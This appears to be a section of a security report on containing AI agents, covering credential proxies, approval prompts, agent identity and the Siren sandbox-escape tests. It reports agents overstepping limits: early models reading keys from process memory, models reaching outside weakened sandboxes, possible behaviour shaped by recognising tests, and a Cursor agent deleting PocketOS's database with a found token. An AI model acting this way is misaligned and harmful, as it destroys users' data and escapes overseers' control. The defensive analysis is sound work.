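The proxy can also hold a request and ask the user before adding the credential. The user then has better information than when approving a shell command. If a test deletes a branch, the harness's prompt might show only `pytest`, while the proxy's prompt can name the repository, the branch and the deletion.

Users may still approve requests without reading them. Anthropic observed that Claude Code users' attention declined, which is better evidence of this than the 93% approval rate it found. The rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a careful user would also approve 93% of requests if only the other 7% were bad.

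Asking for approval less often should help. When Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox where commands could run without approval, prompts fell by 84%. Kenney and colleagues suggest keeping approvals for requests such as transfers, deletions, publication outside the company, changes to privileges or production systems, bulk exports and expensive calls. With a list like that, the agent could read issues and push to its own branch without prompting the user, but would need approval to delete something.

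Some users prefer to watch the agent and step in. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often. Watching works when an agent drifts slowly away from its task, but it's much less useful when a single request can do the damage.

A model can make some of these decisions instead, as Claude Code's auto mode does. Auto mode blocks only about 0.4% of harmless commands, but it lets some unwanted actions through. Anthropic describes it as one layer of defence inside a sandbox, not a substitute for the sandbox. If an agent runs overnight with nobody to ask, the proxy can refuse every request that needs approval.

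### Models that use credentials nobody gave them

All these controls apply to credentials that the owner assigned to the agent, so an agent that finds another key can get around them. jc-aiwiki's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on that model, describes early versions that searched Linux's process files for credentials. In some cases they read keys for messaging services, source control and Anthropic's API from the memory of running programs.

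Anthropic now tests for this behaviour before it releases a model. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox, with something outside that would help it finish. *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026) reports that Siren has 26 flawed sandboxes, including containers and virtual machines, and more than 1,700 scenarios. The bait is a file, a credential or a simulated internet service. The task may be urgent or require a search, but it never tells the model to leave the sandbox or permits it to use the bait. A second, hardened sandbox surrounds the weak one to protect real systems.

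Two sets of results came out in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported how often models used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. The Siren results followed two weeks later:

| Model | Used outside credentials or files, launch report | Misused outside resources, Siren report |
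|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Not given | 12.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The Siren column gives one range for the Claude 5.5 models and Mythos 5.2 together. The columns probably differ because the launch report counted any use of outside resources, while the Siren measure counts only use without reasonable authorisation. Both columns show a large improvement from Mythos 5 to the newest models.

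The newest models still tried to reach outside the sandbox in 21–32% of scenarios. Many looked at what was there, though they rarely misused what they found. A model that opens a file of passwords brings them into its context even if it doesn't use them.

These percentages aren't rates for ordinary work, as Anthropic cautions, because every scenario had both a weak sandbox and a reason to leave it. The models also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, and they may have behaved differently if they recognised that they were being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points to a separate set of audits in which Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and let this shape a real choice, in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how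 this changes the model's behaviour. If it makes the model more careful, the audits understate the risk, and the sandbox results could too.

Attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68–96% when the system prompt described the sandbox and its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission. For the newest models, the rate fell to about 2% or less. Anthropic also gave models a tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox and had auto mode check their commands. With all three measures, misuse fell to zero for five models and to 0.1% for Mythos 5.

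An instruction takes little effort to add, so developers should include one. But in these tests the models acted on their own initiative, and no attacker tried to override the instruction. NVIDIA's testers, who did try, routinely got past such instructions. Anthropic also says such measures don't replace fixing the sandbox.

### One token and nine seconds at PocketOS

The PocketOS deletion shows what can happen when an agent finds a powerful key. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was Cursor and the deletion happened on 24 April 2026. The agent found a token for Railway, the cloud company that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that a single call to Railway's API deleted the production database and the backups stored with it.

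PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. In a statement quoted in heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, Crane said that Railway hadn't warned that the same token could delete storage volumes, and that PocketOS would never have stored it had they known. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* adds that Railway's API required no confirmation and didn't restrict the token to one environment.

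The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old, so its customers lost recent reservations until Railway restored the data from its own off-site backups. Railway has since changed the API to prevent similar deletions, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token*.

The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* advises caution because some of the details came from the chatbot's own account. That is a good reason to doubt explanations of why the agent deleted the data, but the deletion itself is much better supported, since Railway had to restore the data.

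Moving the token into a proxy would have kept it out of the file, but might not have saved the database. If the proxy had attached the same token to any request to Railway, the agent could have deleted the volume without finding a key. Filtering requests by method and path probably wouldn't have helped either, because Railway's API uses GraphQL, so the proxy would have had to read the request body to recognize a deletion. A token that could only manage domains would have prevented the deletion with or without the proxy.

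### Whose identity an agent should use

When the proxy attaches a token, the service treats the request as coming from the token's owner, either the user or an account created for the agent. Anthropic considers the choice an open question and thinks the answer may be a mix of the two.

An agent with its own identity can have fewer permissions than its user. A developer who can administer 40 repositories could give the agent access to one, and withdraw that access without losing their own. Investigators can also distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. If an agent borrows its user's token, the service's log may show only that the developer deleted `release-2`. In Kubernetes, Lens sends requests under the agent's own name. In Amazon's cloud, Lens labels each temporary login with the agent's identity, so administrators can trace a request to one agent even when several share a role.

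An agent with its own account can be dangerous when it works for several people, because it may need access to everything any of them uses. An employee could then ask it for a file they aren't allowed to open. Having the agent act under the user's identity avoids this, because the service applies that employee's permissions. Kenney and colleagues prefer a token for each user to a shared administrator token. They cite similar advice from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, which recommends running tools in the user's context.

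An agent that borrows a user's identity gets all of that user's access unless something else narrows it, and users usually have far more access than any one task needs. Borrowing also requires the system to check who is making the request, which is the control NVIDIA's team most often found missing.

A blend would allow a request only if both the user and the agent have permission. GitHub already limits tokens this way for apps that act on a user's behalf. An employee then can't use the agent to open a file they aren't allowed to see, and the agent can't use the employee's administrative rights unless its own permissions include them. The log should record both the user and the agent. After a successful prompt injection, though, even a good log may show only an authorised request.

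For matters beyond containment, Anthropic refers companies to a project on agent identity and authorisation at NIST, the US standards agency. It also recommends guidance on adopting agentic AI from six government agencies, led by Australia's ACSC with CISA of the United States and Britain's NCSC. Maiti noted in March 2026 that NIST had made agent identity and authorisation priorities for standards in February, but hadn't yet published implementation guidance.

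Restricting an agent's identity limits the agent only while it uses that identity. In *AI Insider Threat*, an article for the secret-scanning company GitGuardian, McDaniel (2026) warns that keys in settings files, logs and logged-in command-line tools let an agent act as someone else. Giving PocketOS's agent a limited account would have made no difference once the agent found the Railway token, because Railway would have checked the token's permissions, not the agent's.
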